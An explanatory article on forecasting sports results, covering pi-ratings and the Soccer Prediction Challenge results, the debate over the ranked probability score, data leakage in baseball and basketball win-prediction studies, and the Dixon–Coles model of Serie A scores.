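The winners, Hubáček, Šourek and Železný, used pi-ratings, which Constantinou and Fenton had published in 2013. Each team has two ratings, one for home matches and one for away matches, and a rating of zero means an average team. A rating R corresponds to an expected goal difference against an average opponent of

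g(R) = 10^(|R|/3) − 1

with a minus sign in front if R is negative. The predicted goal difference in a match is g for the home team's home rating minus g for the visitors' away rating.

After the match, the error e is the gap between the predicted and actual goal difference, ignoring its sign. The home team's home rating then changes by

λ × 3 × log₁₀(1 + e)

The home team's home rating goes up if the team did better than predicted and down if it did worse. The visitors' away rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each team's other rating then moves in the same direction as its first, by a fraction γ of that change, because a team that has improved at home has probably improved away too. Constantinou and Fenton set λ, the learning rate that scales the first change, to 0.035 and γ to 0.7.

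Suppose the home team has a home rating of 0.60 and the visitors have an away rating of −0.30. These correspond to 0.585 and −0.259 goals, so the predicted goal difference is 0.585 + 0.259 = 0.844. The home team wins 3–0, so the error is 2.156 and the rating change is 0.035 × 3 × log₁₀(3.156) = 0.052. The home team's home rating rises to 0.652, and its away rating rises by 0.7 × 0.052 = 0.037. The visitors' away rating falls to −0.352, and their home rating falls by 0.037. A 6–0 win would have raised the home team's home rating by 0.083, only about 1.6 times as much. The logarithm limits the effect of heavy defeats because the last few goals are weak evidence of how strong the teams are.

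Hubáček and colleagues calculated every team's ratings before each match and used them as features for XGBoost, a program for fitting gradient-boosted trees. The trees can learn from the data how often teams with similar ratings draw, without anyone choosing a formula for it. They also tried ratings based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, and models that predicted the goal difference instead of the outcome. According to Bunker and colleagues, the trees that predicted the outcome from pi-ratings did best in both validation and the challenge.

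### The other leading entries

Constantinou entered a model that used modified pi-ratings, which gave less weight to the margin of victory and added a measure of form. A team's form rose when it kept doing better than its rating predicted. A Bayesian network took four ratings as input, two for each team. Like pi-football, the model described teams by strength rather than name, so it could forecast a match from past matches in which neither team had played.

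The organisers' own entries used a third rating system. Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2019) report in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Machine Learning for Soccer Outcome Prediction* that their best entry was a nearest-neighbour model, which found past matches with similar ratings. They also tried simple averages over each team's last nine matches, which worked less well than ratings.

Tsokos and colleagues took a more traditional statistical approach, based on the Bradley–Terry model. If two teams have strengths a and b, and draws are impossible, the first team wins with probability

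e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Elo ratings use the same formula and are updated after each match. Tsokos and colleagues did not update strengths this way. In most versions of their model, a team's strength was a weighted sum of features such as form, points so far and last season's goal difference, with the same weights for every team. One version let the weights change during the season, because a team's points total is a better guide to its strength in April than in September.

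They allowed for draws by using two cut-off points on the scale of strength differences. Suppose the home team is stronger by 0.5, including home advantage, and the cut-offs are at −0.6 and 0.6. The probability of a home win is then 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 − 0.5)) = 0.475, the probability of an away win is 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 + 0.5)) = 0.250, and the remaining 0.275 is the probability of a draw. To save computing time, they fitted the models that used features to at most the 20,000 most recent matches, less than a tenth of the database.

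### The results

| Entry | RPS | Correct picks out of 206 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, first entry | 0.2054 | 107 | 51.9% |
| Hubáček and colleagues | 0.2063 | 108 | 52.4% |
| Constantinou | 0.2083 | 106 | 51.5% |
| Tsokos and colleagues | 0.2087 | 111 | 53.9% |
| Organisers, second entry | 0.2149 | 104 | 50.5% |
| Team HEM | 0.2177 | 96 | 46.6% |
| Base rates for each league | 0.2255 | 93 | 45.1% |
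| Team EB | 0.2258 | 100 | 48.5% |
| Base rates for all leagues | 0.2261 | 93 | 45.1% |
| Team LJ (late) | 0.2313 | 85 | 41.3% |
| Team AT | 0.3981 | 80 | 38.8% |
| Team LHE | 0.4515 | 70 | 34.0% |
| Team EDS | 0.4515 | 74 | 35.9% |

Published accounts disagree about how the organisers' models scored. A review by Bunker and colleagues credits the score of 0.2054 to boosted trees that the organisers ran after the contest, and 0.2149 to the nearest-neighbour model. But Berrar and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour model the top-ranking model of the challenge, and a score of 0.2149 would have put it behind three outside teams. The review has probably matched the wrong model to the score.

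The last three teams seem to have submitted certainties instead of probabilities. A forecast that gives one outcome a probability of 1 can only have an RPS of 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying the three averages by 206 gives almost exactly 82, 93 and 93, as expected if every forecast were of this kind. These teams also picked fewer winners than if they had always chosen the home team.

### How little 206 matches can separate

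The statistical model of Tsokos and colleagues made the most correct picks, 111, but came fourth on RPS. Neither ranking reliably separates the top entries. An accuracy near one half, measured on 206 matches, has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 206) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The accuracies of the first four entries differ by at most 2.4 points.

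All entrants forecast the same matches, so some of the luck affected them equally, and comparing two entries is more precise than either score alone. If two entries typically differ by five percentage points in the probability of a home win, the gap between their average RPS has a standard error of roughly 0.002. The gap between Hubáček's team and Tsokos's team is 0.0024, only slightly more than that, so the contest gives no good reason to prefer either boosted trees or a Bradley–Terry model. The leaders' advantage of 0.017 to 0.020 over the base rates is harder to explain by luck.

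Dubitzky and colleagues noted that the best four entries averaged 0.2072 and speculated that this might be close to the limit for data of this kind. However, these entries all condensed the same results into similar measures of team strength, so their agreement may show only that they had the same weaknesses. The figure also depends on which matches were in the test, and a different set of 206 could easily move everybody's average by 0.01.

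### Later scores on the same database

The database and the results of the 206 matches remained public after the contest, and researchers have used them as a benchmark ever since. Robberechts and Davis (2019) reported an RPS of 0.2035 for a simple model based on Elo ratings, slightly better than any 2017 entry, and 0.2020 for bookmakers' odds.

Razali and colleagues then reported much better scores in 2022. They compared three boosted-tree programs using two kinds of Elo rating and pi-ratings. The best combination, CatBoost with pi-ratings, had an RPS of 0.1925 and an accuracy of 55.8%. In a second paper, a neural network called TabNet had an RPS of 0.1956 and the same accuracy. Bunker and colleagues put both models at the top of their results table, above the bookmakers and all the 2017 entries. They concluded that boosted trees using football ratings were the best available models for data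 containing only goals.

The table mixes scores from different tests. Bunker and colleagues mark one study, which compared statistical models on the seasons from 2000–01 to 2005–06, as using a subset of the database. But for another study in the table, published in 2022, Hubáček and colleagues tested their models on 91,155 matches played after July 2010, according to *Evaluating soccer match prediction models* (Yeung, Bunker and colleagues, 2024). Their best RPS in that study, 0.2101, cannot be compared with the 0.2063 they achieved in the contest, because the two scores come from different matches.

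The table does not give the number of matches behind the CatBoost score, but two details suggest, without proving, that it was 206. Predicting 115 of 206 outcomes correctly gives an accuracy of 55.825%, and the published figure is 55.82%. CatBoost and TabNet also had exactly the same accuracy, which can easily happen on 206 matches but would be unlikely on tens of thousands.

If the score does come from the 206 matches, it is surprisingly good. CatBoost would have beaten the bookmakers, who also know about injuries and line-ups, by 0.0095. That is more than twice the bookmakers' lead over the 2017 winners, who used the same type of ratings and a similar algorithm. An improvement that large from switching to a similar algorithm would need confirmation on new matches. If the score comes from other matches, we can't use it to compare CatBoost with the 2017 entries.

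### How reuse wears out a test

A test set becomes less reliable each time researchers use it to decide which methods are promising. Suppose 20 groups each build a model exactly as good as the 2017 winner, train it only on earlier matches, and score it once on the 206 test matches. With a standard error of 0.002, the luckiest group will beat the winner by about 0.004 on average, nearly as much as the bookmakers did. That group has an apparent improvement to publish, and the others have little to report.

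Other researchers read the paper, adopt its ratings and algorithm, and try variations. The luckiest variation again looks like an improvement. Even though every group keeps its training data separate from the test matches, together they have used the 206 matches to choose among models. The matches now serve as validation data, and the best published score overstates how well its model would predict new matches. The same thing can happen within a single study that scores nine combinations of ratings and algorithms on the test matches and reports the best.

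The 2017 entrants could not have overfitted to the test results, because the matches had not been played yet. Every later study on the same matches carries that risk, and researchers can avoid it only by forecasting matches that have not yet been played.

### The 2023 challenge

The organisers ran a second contest in April 2023, with 302,691 past matches for training. Entrants could use any public data and had to submit forecasts by 13 April for 736 matches from 44 leagues, scheduled for 14 to 30 April. Entrants' final scores cover 714 matches, because the others were moved, rescheduled or abandoned. Since this is more matches than in 2017, luck affects the scores a little over half as much as it did then.

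Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2024), in *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*, compared their models with bookmakers' odds and simple baselines. For each match, they took the average odds from about 13 bookmakers and removed the margin.

| Forecast | RPS on 714 matches |
|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.2063 |
| Organisers' neural network (after the deadline) | 0.2113 |
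| Organisers' nearest-neighbour model | 0.2117 |
| Organisers' ordinal forest | 0.2150 |
| Yeung and colleagues | 0.2195 |
| Average of the two teams' records that season | 0.2199 |
| Base rates for each league, all seasons | 0.2238 |

The bookmakers beat every entrant, even though the rules allowed odds as an input. Their lead over the organisers' best on-time entry was 0.0054, several times the likely standard error of the difference between two similar forecasts on 714 matches.

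The entry by Yeung and colleagues shows how much validation results can differ from results on future matches. They first found, as Razali's team had, that CatBoost with pi-ratings worked best, then developed a neural network that used each team's last five matches. On their validation matches, the network had a better RPS than any published model from the 2017 contest. In the 2023 contest, their entry finished 16th, only slightly better than a simple baseline. That baseline estimates the chance of a home win by averaging the home team's share of wins that season with the visitors' share of defeats, and it estimates the chances of a draw and an away win in the same way.

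Overfitting during validation may have caused this. Another possible reason is that Yeung and colleagues compared scores from different matches, and their validation matches may have been easier to forecast. The organisers' models also did worse on the contest matches than on past matches held back for testing. Their ordinal forest, a set of decision trees adapted to ordered outcomes, scored 0.2117 on the past matches and 0.2150 on the contest matches.

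The organisers' models used only the scores of past matches, and they worked best with a surprisingly long history. Berrar and colleagues tried every window from 9 to 100 matches and got the best average result with 40, which is more than a full season in most leagues. Football followers might judge a team on only its last 5 to 15 matches. For the German Bundesliga, the best window was 64. Luck apparently affects recent results so much that a longer record is a better guide, even if the squad has changed in the meantime.

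One of the organisers' experiments after the deadline shows that searching through many models does little harm when they are compared on enough matches. A naive Bayes model with all 18 features had an RPS of 0.2689, much worse than the base rates. Many of the features measured nearly the same thing, and the model counted the same evidence repeatedly because it assumes that features are independent. The organisers then built a model for every possible set of four features, 3,060 in all, and kept the one that did best on past matches held back for testing. It scored 0.2137 on those matches and 0.2159 in the contest, a smaller decline than the ordinal forest's. The organisers held back 30,000 matches for the forest. If they used as many here, luck would shift the gap between two similar models by only about 0.0002, so even the luckiest of the 3,060 could not have gained much. The same search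 on 206 matches would have been far more misleading.

The 2023 Soccer Prediction Challenge also asked for the exact score of each match, in whole goals, and scored the predictions by squared error. The bookmakers came 14th out of 26, behind a baseline that predicted the same score for every match in a league. For the English Premier League, where home teams were averaging 1.62 goals and visitors 1.13, that baseline always predicted 2–1. Berrar and colleagues found the bookmakers' result hard to explain, but the scoring measure probably accounts for much of it. The organisers used the score with the shortest odds, which is the most likely one, as the bookmakers' prediction. A team that averages 1.62 goals is most likely to score one, but predicting two gives the smallest squared error on average, because two is the whole number nearest to 1.62. The bookmakers' odds may therefore have been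 excellent even though the scores taken from them ranked low.

### The dispute over the ranked probability score

Both contests ranked their probability forecasts by RPS, following a 2012 argument by Constantinou and Fenton. They argued that when a team is winning by one goal, a forecast of a draw is closer to the truth than a forecast of a defeat, because the team is one goal away from a draw and two from a defeat. Dubitzky and colleagues compare two forecasts for a match that the home team wins. The forecasts give the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Both have a Brier score of 0.26 and a log loss of 0.511, but the first, which Dubitzky and colleagues consider clearly better, has an RPS of 0.085, and the second has an RPS of 0.125.

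Edward Wheatcroft argued against the RPS in 2021. In his view, a home win is evidence about how likely a home win was, but not about whether a draw was more likely than an away win, so the RPS rewards the first forecaster for something the match did not test. He preferred the ignorance score, which is log loss with base-2 logarithms.

The two measures can disagree about which forecast was better. Suppose the home team wins a match for which two forecasters gave these probabilities:

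| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | RPS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.598 |

Forecaster B has the better log loss because B gave the actual result a higher probability. Forecaster A has the better RPS because A had almost ruled out an away win. Someone who thinks in terms of goals might prefer A's forecast, but a bettor who split a stake across the three outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities, at a bookmaker's odds, would have won more by following B.

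Both measures favour the true probabilities in the long run, but they can differ in how many matches are needed to identify the better forecaster. In Wheatcroft's simulations, the ignorance score, a form of log loss, was more efficient than the RPS or the Brier score. The advantage can be small. If the true probabilities are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 and an overconfident forecaster reports 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, detecting the error with the same confidence takes about 14% more matches with the RPS than with log loss. When both forecasters are wrong, the two measures can rank them differently no matter how many matches are played, and the choice of measure then depends on which errors matter to the user.

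In an open contest, log loss has the drawback that giving 100% probability to one wrong result makes a forecaster's average loss infinite. If the last three teams in 2017 did submit forecasts of 100%, the organisers could not have ranked them by log loss without first setting a minimum probability for every outcome.

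## Baseball studies that report 56% and 94% accuracy for the same task

Baseball has no shared test like the Soccer Prediction Challenge, so researchers choose their own seasons, inputs and test methods. *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (Allen and Savala, 2025) compared four earlier studies that predicted the winners of Major League Baseball (MLB) games. Jia and colleagues (2013), Soto Valero (2016) and Elfrink (2018) reported accuracies between 55% and 60%. *Use of Machine Learning and Deep Learning to Predict the Outcomes* (Huang and Li, 2021) reported 94%.

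| Study | Training seasons | Test seasons | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 2007–2011 | 2012 | 59.6% |
| Soto Valero | 2005–2014 | same seasons, ten-fold cross-validation | 58.9% |
| Elfrink | 1930–2015 | 2016 | 55.5% |
| Huang and Li | 2019 | same season, five-fold cross-validation | 94.2% |

The home team wins about 53% of MLB games and the betting favourite wins about 60%, according to research that Bunker and Susnjak cite. If the 94% accuracy were a genuine forecasting result, bookmakers would have been missing most of what decides a baseball game.

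### Inputs from the game itself

Huang and Li collected 4,858 records from the 2019 season and call them games, but each game appears twice, once from each team's side. That season, 28 teams played 162 games each and two played 161, which adds up to 4,858 team records from 2,429 games.

Each record contains a team's batting totals, its pitching figures and whether it played at home. Huang and Li took the batting totals "in each game", and their pitching inputs include innings pitched and batters faced. These statistics describe the same game whose winner the models pick, so they aren't available until it ends.

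The 25 inputs of the best model come close to giving the score, even though they do not include runs. A team that made twelve hits and allowed five has usually won. Another input is the earned run average (ERA), the number of earned runs a team allows per nine innings. If it covers only the one game, as the batting totals do, an ERA of 3.00 over nine innings means the team allowed exactly three earned runs.

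Putouts reveal even more about the result. The fielding team gets one putout for every out, and three outs end the other side's turn at bat. The visitors bat first in each of the nine innings. If the home team is ahead after the visitors' ninth turn, it does not bat again, and the visitors finish with 24 putouts. If the home team takes the lead during its own ninth turn, the game stops at once, and the visitors finish with 24, 25 or 26. In a nine-inning game, the visitors therefore reach 27 only if they win. A model could use putouts and the home-or-away label alone to get nearly all of the visitors' records right, and those records are half of the data. Huang and Li's feature selection kept both putouts and the label.

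They also compared two sets of inputs, one with figures for the starting pitcher only and one with figures for every pitcher who played. Their neural network's accuracy was 92.1% with the first set and 94.2% with the second, and they concluded that relief pitchers, who replace the starter during the game, can be decisive. A simpler explanation is that the second set includes more information about what happened in the game, which makes the result easier to infer. Before the game, nobody knows which relief pitchers will play or how many hits they will allow.

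### Cross-validation within one season

Allen and Savala noticed that the 94% was far from other results and suggested a different cause. Huang and Li had trained and tested their models on a single season with cross-validation, so links between games in the same season might have helped the models. This is a flaw, because later games helped to forecast earlier ones, but its effect is much too small to explain the gap. Soto Valero also used cross-validation and got 58.9%, slightly less than the 59.6% that Jia and colleagues got by testing on a later season. Even a model that learned every team's exact strength from the rest of the season would score far below 94%, because the best MLB teams lose about a third of their games.

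Training Huang and Li's models on games from April to July 2019 and testing them on August and September could separate the two explanations. Accuracy should fall to about 60% if cross-validation was the main problem, but stay close to 94% if the inputs were, because putouts reveal a game's result as reliably in September as in April.

Huang and Li also made the mistakes of rescaling the inputs and selecting features before they divided the data. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes by running 600 pairs of tests, one with the mistake and one without, on eight datasets from outside sport. Rescaling made practically no difference. Selecting features using the test data and copying test cases into the training data were among the three mistakes that inflated results, but these raised accuracy by only one to two percentage points on average. The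 accuracy gap between Huang and Li's study and the other baseball studies is about 35 points. Sharma did not test inputs recorded after the outcome, and warned that leakage in real projects can have far larger effects than in the experiment.

Allen and Savala may have missed the problem because they compared the studies' inputs by abbreviation. Several of the lists include hits, on-base percentage and ERA, and Allen and Savala described Huang and Li's data as similar to that of past studies. But "OBP" can mean a team's on-base percentage over its earlier games, which is a legitimate input to a forecast, or its on-base percentage in the game being predicted, which is part of the result.

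### Season statistics without a cut-off date

The same question applies to Allen and Savala's own models. The pair used 46,159 games and 83 inputs, trained the models on the 2001 to 2015 seasons, and tested them on 2016 to 2019. They compared their models with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, which used an Elo rating adjusted for home advantage, travel, rest and the starting pitcher.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Log loss |
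|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.9% | 0.642 |
| Support vector machine | 62.4% | 0.653 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.2% | 0.649 |
| Neural network | 62.1% | 0.650 |
| Boosted trees | 61.1% | 0.664 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 57.0% | 0.677 |
| Always the home team | 53.2% | – |

Four seasons contain about 9,700 games, so luck cannot explain a lead of six percentage points over FiveThirtyEight. Giving every home team a 53.2% chance would have produced a log loss of 0.691. FiveThirtyEight improved on that by 0.014 and logistic regression by 0.049, about three and a half times as much.

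Whether this is a real advance depends on what period the inputs cover. Some are values from the previous season, which were known before the games were played. Others are batting and pitching statistics for what Allen and Savala call the current or given season, and they do not say whether these stop on the day before each game or run to the end of the season. Either is possible, because their sources include Lahman's database, which gives season totals, and Retrosheet, which has records of individual games from which they could have calculated running averages.

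If the statistics stop before each game, the result is remarkable, because logistic regression beat a well-known public forecaster by a wide margin and picked winners more often than betting favourites usually win. The next step would be to record forecasts before new games and see whether the lead lasts. If the statistics cover the whole season, nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, and the test measures how well a season's totals explain the games that produced them. Using only the statistics available before each game, accuracy would probably fall towards FiveThirtyEight's 57%.

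The results are easier to explain if the inputs were whole-season statistics, but they don't prove it. Five very different algorithms all beat FiveThirtyEight by at least four points, so the advantage must come mainly from the inputs. Logistic regression gave the home team at least a 75% chance in 1,095 games, while FiveThirtyEight did so in only nine. That confidence was justified, since the home teams won those games by an average of three runs. A thousand one-sided games are much easier to identify after the season, when it is clear which teams collapsed and which pitchers had a great year. However, the 83 inputs include detailed statistics on starting pitchers, and Allen and Savala may have found something useful in them.

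### How a full-season average gives away later results

Suppose two invented teams, the Hawks and the Owls, meet in the 81st game of a 162-game season.

| Team | First 80 games | Last 82 games | Whole season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 40 wins (50%) | 55 wins (67%) | 95 wins (59%) |
| Owls | 44 wins (55%) | 35 wins (43%) | 79 wins (49%) |

On the morning of the game, the Owls have the better record. The full-season figures favour the Hawks, but only because they count games not yet played, including this one. A model given the full-season percentages will tend to pick the Hawks and will often be right, because the Hawks win two thirds of their games from here on. A model that also has the record so far can subtract the Hawks' current 40 wins from their season total of 95 to get exactly how many of their remaining games they will win.

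The effect can appear even if no team really improves. In a league where every game is a coin toss, luck alone will leave some teams with more than 90 wins and others with fewer than 72 over a 162-game season. Someone who always picks the team with the better final record will be right about 54% of the time, although no real forecast could beat 50%. This happens because the final records include the games being predicted, so each result improves the winner's record and worsens the loser's. The gain would be different in a real league.

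Testing on later seasons does not keep future results out of the model's inputs, just as it did not with the football league table downloaded after the round. For each game in 2016, the model would still receive averages that include the rest of 2016.

Two of Allen and Savala's other figures do rely on hindsight. They combined their models in groups of three and estimated that the best possible combination would reach about 75%. This estimate counts a game as correct if at least one of the three models picked the winner, so it uses the result to choose which model to follow. By that standard, three coin tosses per game would average 87.5%.

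The other figure comes from simulated bets on the run line, which usually requires the favourite to win by at least two runs. Betting on every game lost 51% of the money staked. Allen and Savala then tried 400 pairs of probability cut-offs that limited the bets to the most confident forecasts, and some pairs made a profit. The highest returns came from betting on about 25 to 50 games a season. But they chose the cut-offs on the test seasons, which makes those seasons validation data. With 400 attempts and so few bets, luck alone would also produce some profitable pairs. The 51% loss is hard to explain too, because even random bets should lose little more than the bookmaker's margin in the long run. There may be an error in the payouts.

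### Eight types of leakage

Researchers in other fields make such mistakes too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted them into eight types. They define leakage broadly, as a misleading relationship between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data, so their list includes some errors unrelated to time.

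| Type of leakage | Example from sport |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The nearest-neighbour model of Tottenham's results, which got 37 of 38 matches right in its own training season |
| Preparing training and test data together | Huang and Li's rescaling of each input by its lowest and highest values in all 4,858 records |
| Selecting features with the test data | Huang and Li's choice of 25 inputs before cross-validation |
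| Duplicates | The Venezuelan season entered twice in the football data, if one copy of a match is in the training data and the other in the test data |
| Features that are not legitimate | Putouts from the game whose winner the model picks |
| Temporal leakage | Training on September games to forecast games in April |
| Training and test cases that are not independent | Two records of one game, with one in the training data and the other in the test data |
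| A biased choice of test cases | Leaving out drawn football matches before measuring accuracy |

A full-season average belongs in the category of illegitimate features. Kapoor and Narayanan give a medical example, a model that predicted high blood pressure and had the use of blood-pressure drugs as an input. They do not divide the category further, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject. Anyone who knows baseball can see why putouts reveal the winner, but a general-purpose program for checking data would treat them like any other column of numbers.

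Leaving out draws can greatly increase a model's reported accuracy. Bunker and Susnjak describe a football model by Danisik and colleagues that was 52.5% accurate on wins, draws and defeats, and 70.2% accurate without the draws. Nobody knows before kick-off which matches will be drawn, so the higher figure does not apply to any real set of fixtures. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

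They found 22 reviews from 17 fields that identified errors of this kind, affecting 294 papers. They consider this a minimum, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems.

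Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that forecast civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models were no longer substantially better.

Sport is not on the Princeton list, perhaps only because nobody has done a suitable review. *Machine Learning in Baseball Analytics*, a survey of the field, found that only a small fraction of studies rigorously followed good practice in preparing data and training and testing models.

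### The same mistake in basketball

Four years after Huang and Li's paper, He and Choi used the same kind of data for basketball in *Stacked ensemble model for NBA game outcome prediction analysis* (August 2025). They took 3,690 games from three seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA) and made two records of each game, one per team. Their inputs include two-point shots, three-point shots, free throws, rebounds and steals.

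The ranges of these inputs show that they come from single games. The number of successful free throws, for example, runs from 0 to 44, which is possible for one night but not for a season's average. A team's score is

2 × (two-point shots made) + 3 × (three-point shots made) + (free throws made)

so the inputs give the exact number of points that the team scored. With the averages that He and Choi report, the formula gives 2 × 29.05 + 3 × 12.5 + 17.45 = 113 points, a normal score for one NBA team. The model does not receive the opponent's score directly, but defensive rebounds show how often the opponent missed, and steals show how often it lost the ball.

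He and Choi then put a random 80% of the records into the training data, reasoning that games are independent of one another. But the two records of the same game are not independent, because if one is a win, the other is a loss. For about four in five test records, the other team's record of the same game would be in the training data.

Models like this can still be useful to describe what winning teams do. Bunker and Susnjak report that Ivanković and colleagues predicted Serbian basketball results with 66.4% accuracy from shooting percentages in different areas of the court, and with almost 81% after adding rebounds, steals and other statistics. Ivanković's team concluded that play under the basket was crucial, which a coach might find helpful. But readers shouldn't treat the 81% as a forecasting record. He and Choi suggest that their results could help sports bettors as well as coaches,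 but a bettor has none of the inputs before the game.

Loeffelholz and colleagues dealt with this in an earlier NBA study, which Bunker and Susnjak also describe. They held back 30 games, treated them as unplayed, and replaced each game's own statistics with the teams' averages. Their best model picked 74.3% of the winners. Thirty games are too few for a precise estimate, and the averages would still need to come only from earlier games, but the method can forecast games that haven't been played.

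### Checks that expose leakage

The most direct check is for the developer to record when each input value became known and have the program reject any value that became known after the game started. *WorldCup Arena (2026)*, a test of language models on the football World Cup, uses a version of this check. Its developers kept 46 dated versions of their files on the teams and recorded which version the model received for each forecast.

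When a dataset has no such dates, a developer can delete every result from the day of the game onwards and recalculate the inputs. A legitimate input will not change. In the invented example, the Hawks' winning percentage would drop from 59% to 50%, revealing that it was a full-season average. The developer can also test the check by adding a timing error on purpose, as the study of the Italian football league did.

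Bookmakers' odds provide a second check because they show roughly how well anyone can predict a game. When Soto Valero trained a model on 2005 to 2013 and tested it on 2014, its picks were not significantly more accurate than those taken from the odds, which is a believable result for a baseball model. A model with 94% accuracy, betting on evenly matched games at typical decimal odds of 1.91, would return an average of 0.94 × 1.91 = £1.80 for each £1 bet. Allen and Savala used run-line odds for their betting simulation, but comparing their probabilities with ordinary win odds on the same games would better test whether 62.9% is plausible.

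Large improvements also deserve suspicion, but what counts as too large depends on the subject. In *When Administrative Networks Fail (2025)*, a study of which engineering students drop out, the first models achieved perfect scores. The researchers took this as a warning and found two inputs, current enrolment and graduation status, that the university had recorded after the outcome. When they removed these inputs, the main score fell from 1.00 to about 0.94, which they considered realistic for student records. In predicting baseball winners, a score that high should also raise suspicion.

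In ice hockey, the best accuracy in Bunker and Susnjak's review rose from 60% to 92% between 2014 and 2019. They credited more features, more matches and better algorithms, but a jump that large is a good reason to check the date of every input before accepting that explanation.

Leakage can also produce small improvements. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction (2026)* compares models with and without inputs that form part of the definition of the disease. Accuracy was 92.5% to 97.5% without those inputs and 98.75% to 100% with them, a gain of a few points that would not have looked suspicious by itself.

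A developer who suspects a leak can fit the model with one or two inputs at a time. If putouts and the home-or-away label alone identify nearly every visiting winner, the developer has found the leak. Leaks from full-season averages are harder to find this way because each average improves accuracy only a little.

Forecasting a game before it is played is a more practical test. Huang and Li's models could not do this because they need hits and putouts from the game itself. Allen and Savala's models could use the statistics available that morning, and a season of such forecasts would show how much of their 62.9% accuracy remains.

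## Italian league football, 2007 to 2026: does a model add anything to the bookmaker's price?

In the 2023 Soccer Prediction Challenge, the bookmakers' odds beat every entrant. The entrants' models could still have been useful to someone who already had the odds, because a weaker forecaster may know something a stronger one has missed. A club physiotherapist, for example, may be a poor judge of matches in general but know that the striker can hardly walk. In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (August 2026), Pitcan looked for such information in all 7,220 matches played over nineteen seasons of Serie A, Italy's top division, from 2007–08 to 2025–26.

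Pitcan forecast the matches with an established model of football scores, then looked for the mixture of the model's forecasts and the closing price that best predicted the results. The closing price alone predicted them best.

### Rating attack and defence

Dixon and Coles (1997) developed the model in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, using English matches from 1992 to 1995. They hoped to find weaknesses in bookmakers' odds, but the thesis *A statistical approach to sports betting* notes that the uncertainty range around their simulated profits generally included zero. The betting industry still treats the model as a point of reference, according to Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni (2021) in *On the dependence in football match outcomes*.

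Each team has an attack rating and a defence rating, and a high defence rating means that the team concedes a lot. The average number of goals to expect from the home team is

λ = e^(home advantage + home team's attack + visitors' defence)

and from the visitors

μ = e^(visitors' attack + home team's defence)

Suppose home advantage is 0.20, the home team has an attack rating of 0.25 and a defence rating of −0.10, and the away team has an attack rating of 0.10 and a defence rating of 0.05. Then λ = e^0.50 = 1.65 goals and μ = e^0 = 1.00 goal.

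The model turns these averages into probabilities for each score with the Poisson distribution, which gives a team that averages λ goals a probability of e^(−λ) × λ^k / k! of scoring exactly k. The home team scores none, one or two goals with probabilities of 19.2%, 31.7% and 26.1%, and the away team with probabilities of 36.8%, 36.8% and 18.4%. If the two counts are independent, the probability of a 1–0 home win is 0.317 × 0.368, or 11.7%. Adding up the probabilities of all the scores that lead to each result gives 52.6% for a home win, 24.5% for a draw and 22.9% for an away win.

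Two ratings per team let the model account for how many goals a match is likely to produce, which a single Elo rating cannot do. Under this model, two evenly matched teams draw 31% of the time if they average one goal each, but only 24% if they average 1.5 goals each. The Elo rating difference is the same in both cases.

### The correction for low scores

Independent Poisson counts tend to produce too few draws. Dixon and Coles corrected this by changing the probabilities of four scores, using one extra number, ρ. The table uses ρ = −0.05 for the example match.

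| Score | Multiply by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − λμρ | 7.07% | 7.66% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μρ | 11.66% | 11.08% |
| 0–1 | 1 + λρ | 7.07% | 6.49% |
| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 11.66% | 12.25% |

The probabilities of the two draws each rise by 0.58 percentage points, and those of the two narrow wins each fall by the same amount. The total therefore stays at 100%, and each team's average number of goals does not change. The final forecast is 52.0% for a home win, 25.7% for a draw and 22.3% for an away win.

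The correction does not change the probability of any score in which either side has two or more goals. Petretta and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In 9,130 matches from the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 4–0 home wins were about 21% more common than independent goal counts would imply, and 4–4 draws were about half as common. But they urge caution because they pooled the goals of all teams. Strong teams often beat weak ones 4–0, so this pattern would appear even if the two goal counts in any given match were independent. The evidence against independence was also weakest in Serie A.

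### How quickly old matches lose weight

For a league of 20 teams, the model has 40 team ratings, plus home advantage and ρ. The computer searches for the values that give the highest probability to past scores. Teams change, though, so Dixon and Coles made older matches count for less. A match played t days ago gets a weight of

e^(−ξt)

where ξ is the decay rate. With Pitcan's rate of 0.002 per day, a match from a year ago counts 48% as much as one played today, and a match from three years ago counts 11% as much.

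The computer can't choose ξ in the same way as the ratings, which it picks to maximise the weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to past scores. These logarithms are negative, so the sum is highest when all the weights are close to zero, and the search would always pick a ξ so high that past matches counted for almost nothing. Dixon and Coles instead tried different values of ξ, forecast each match from earlier ones only, and kept the value that gave the highest probabilities to the actual results. This was a walk-forward test used for validation, twenty years before the first Soccer Prediction Challenge.

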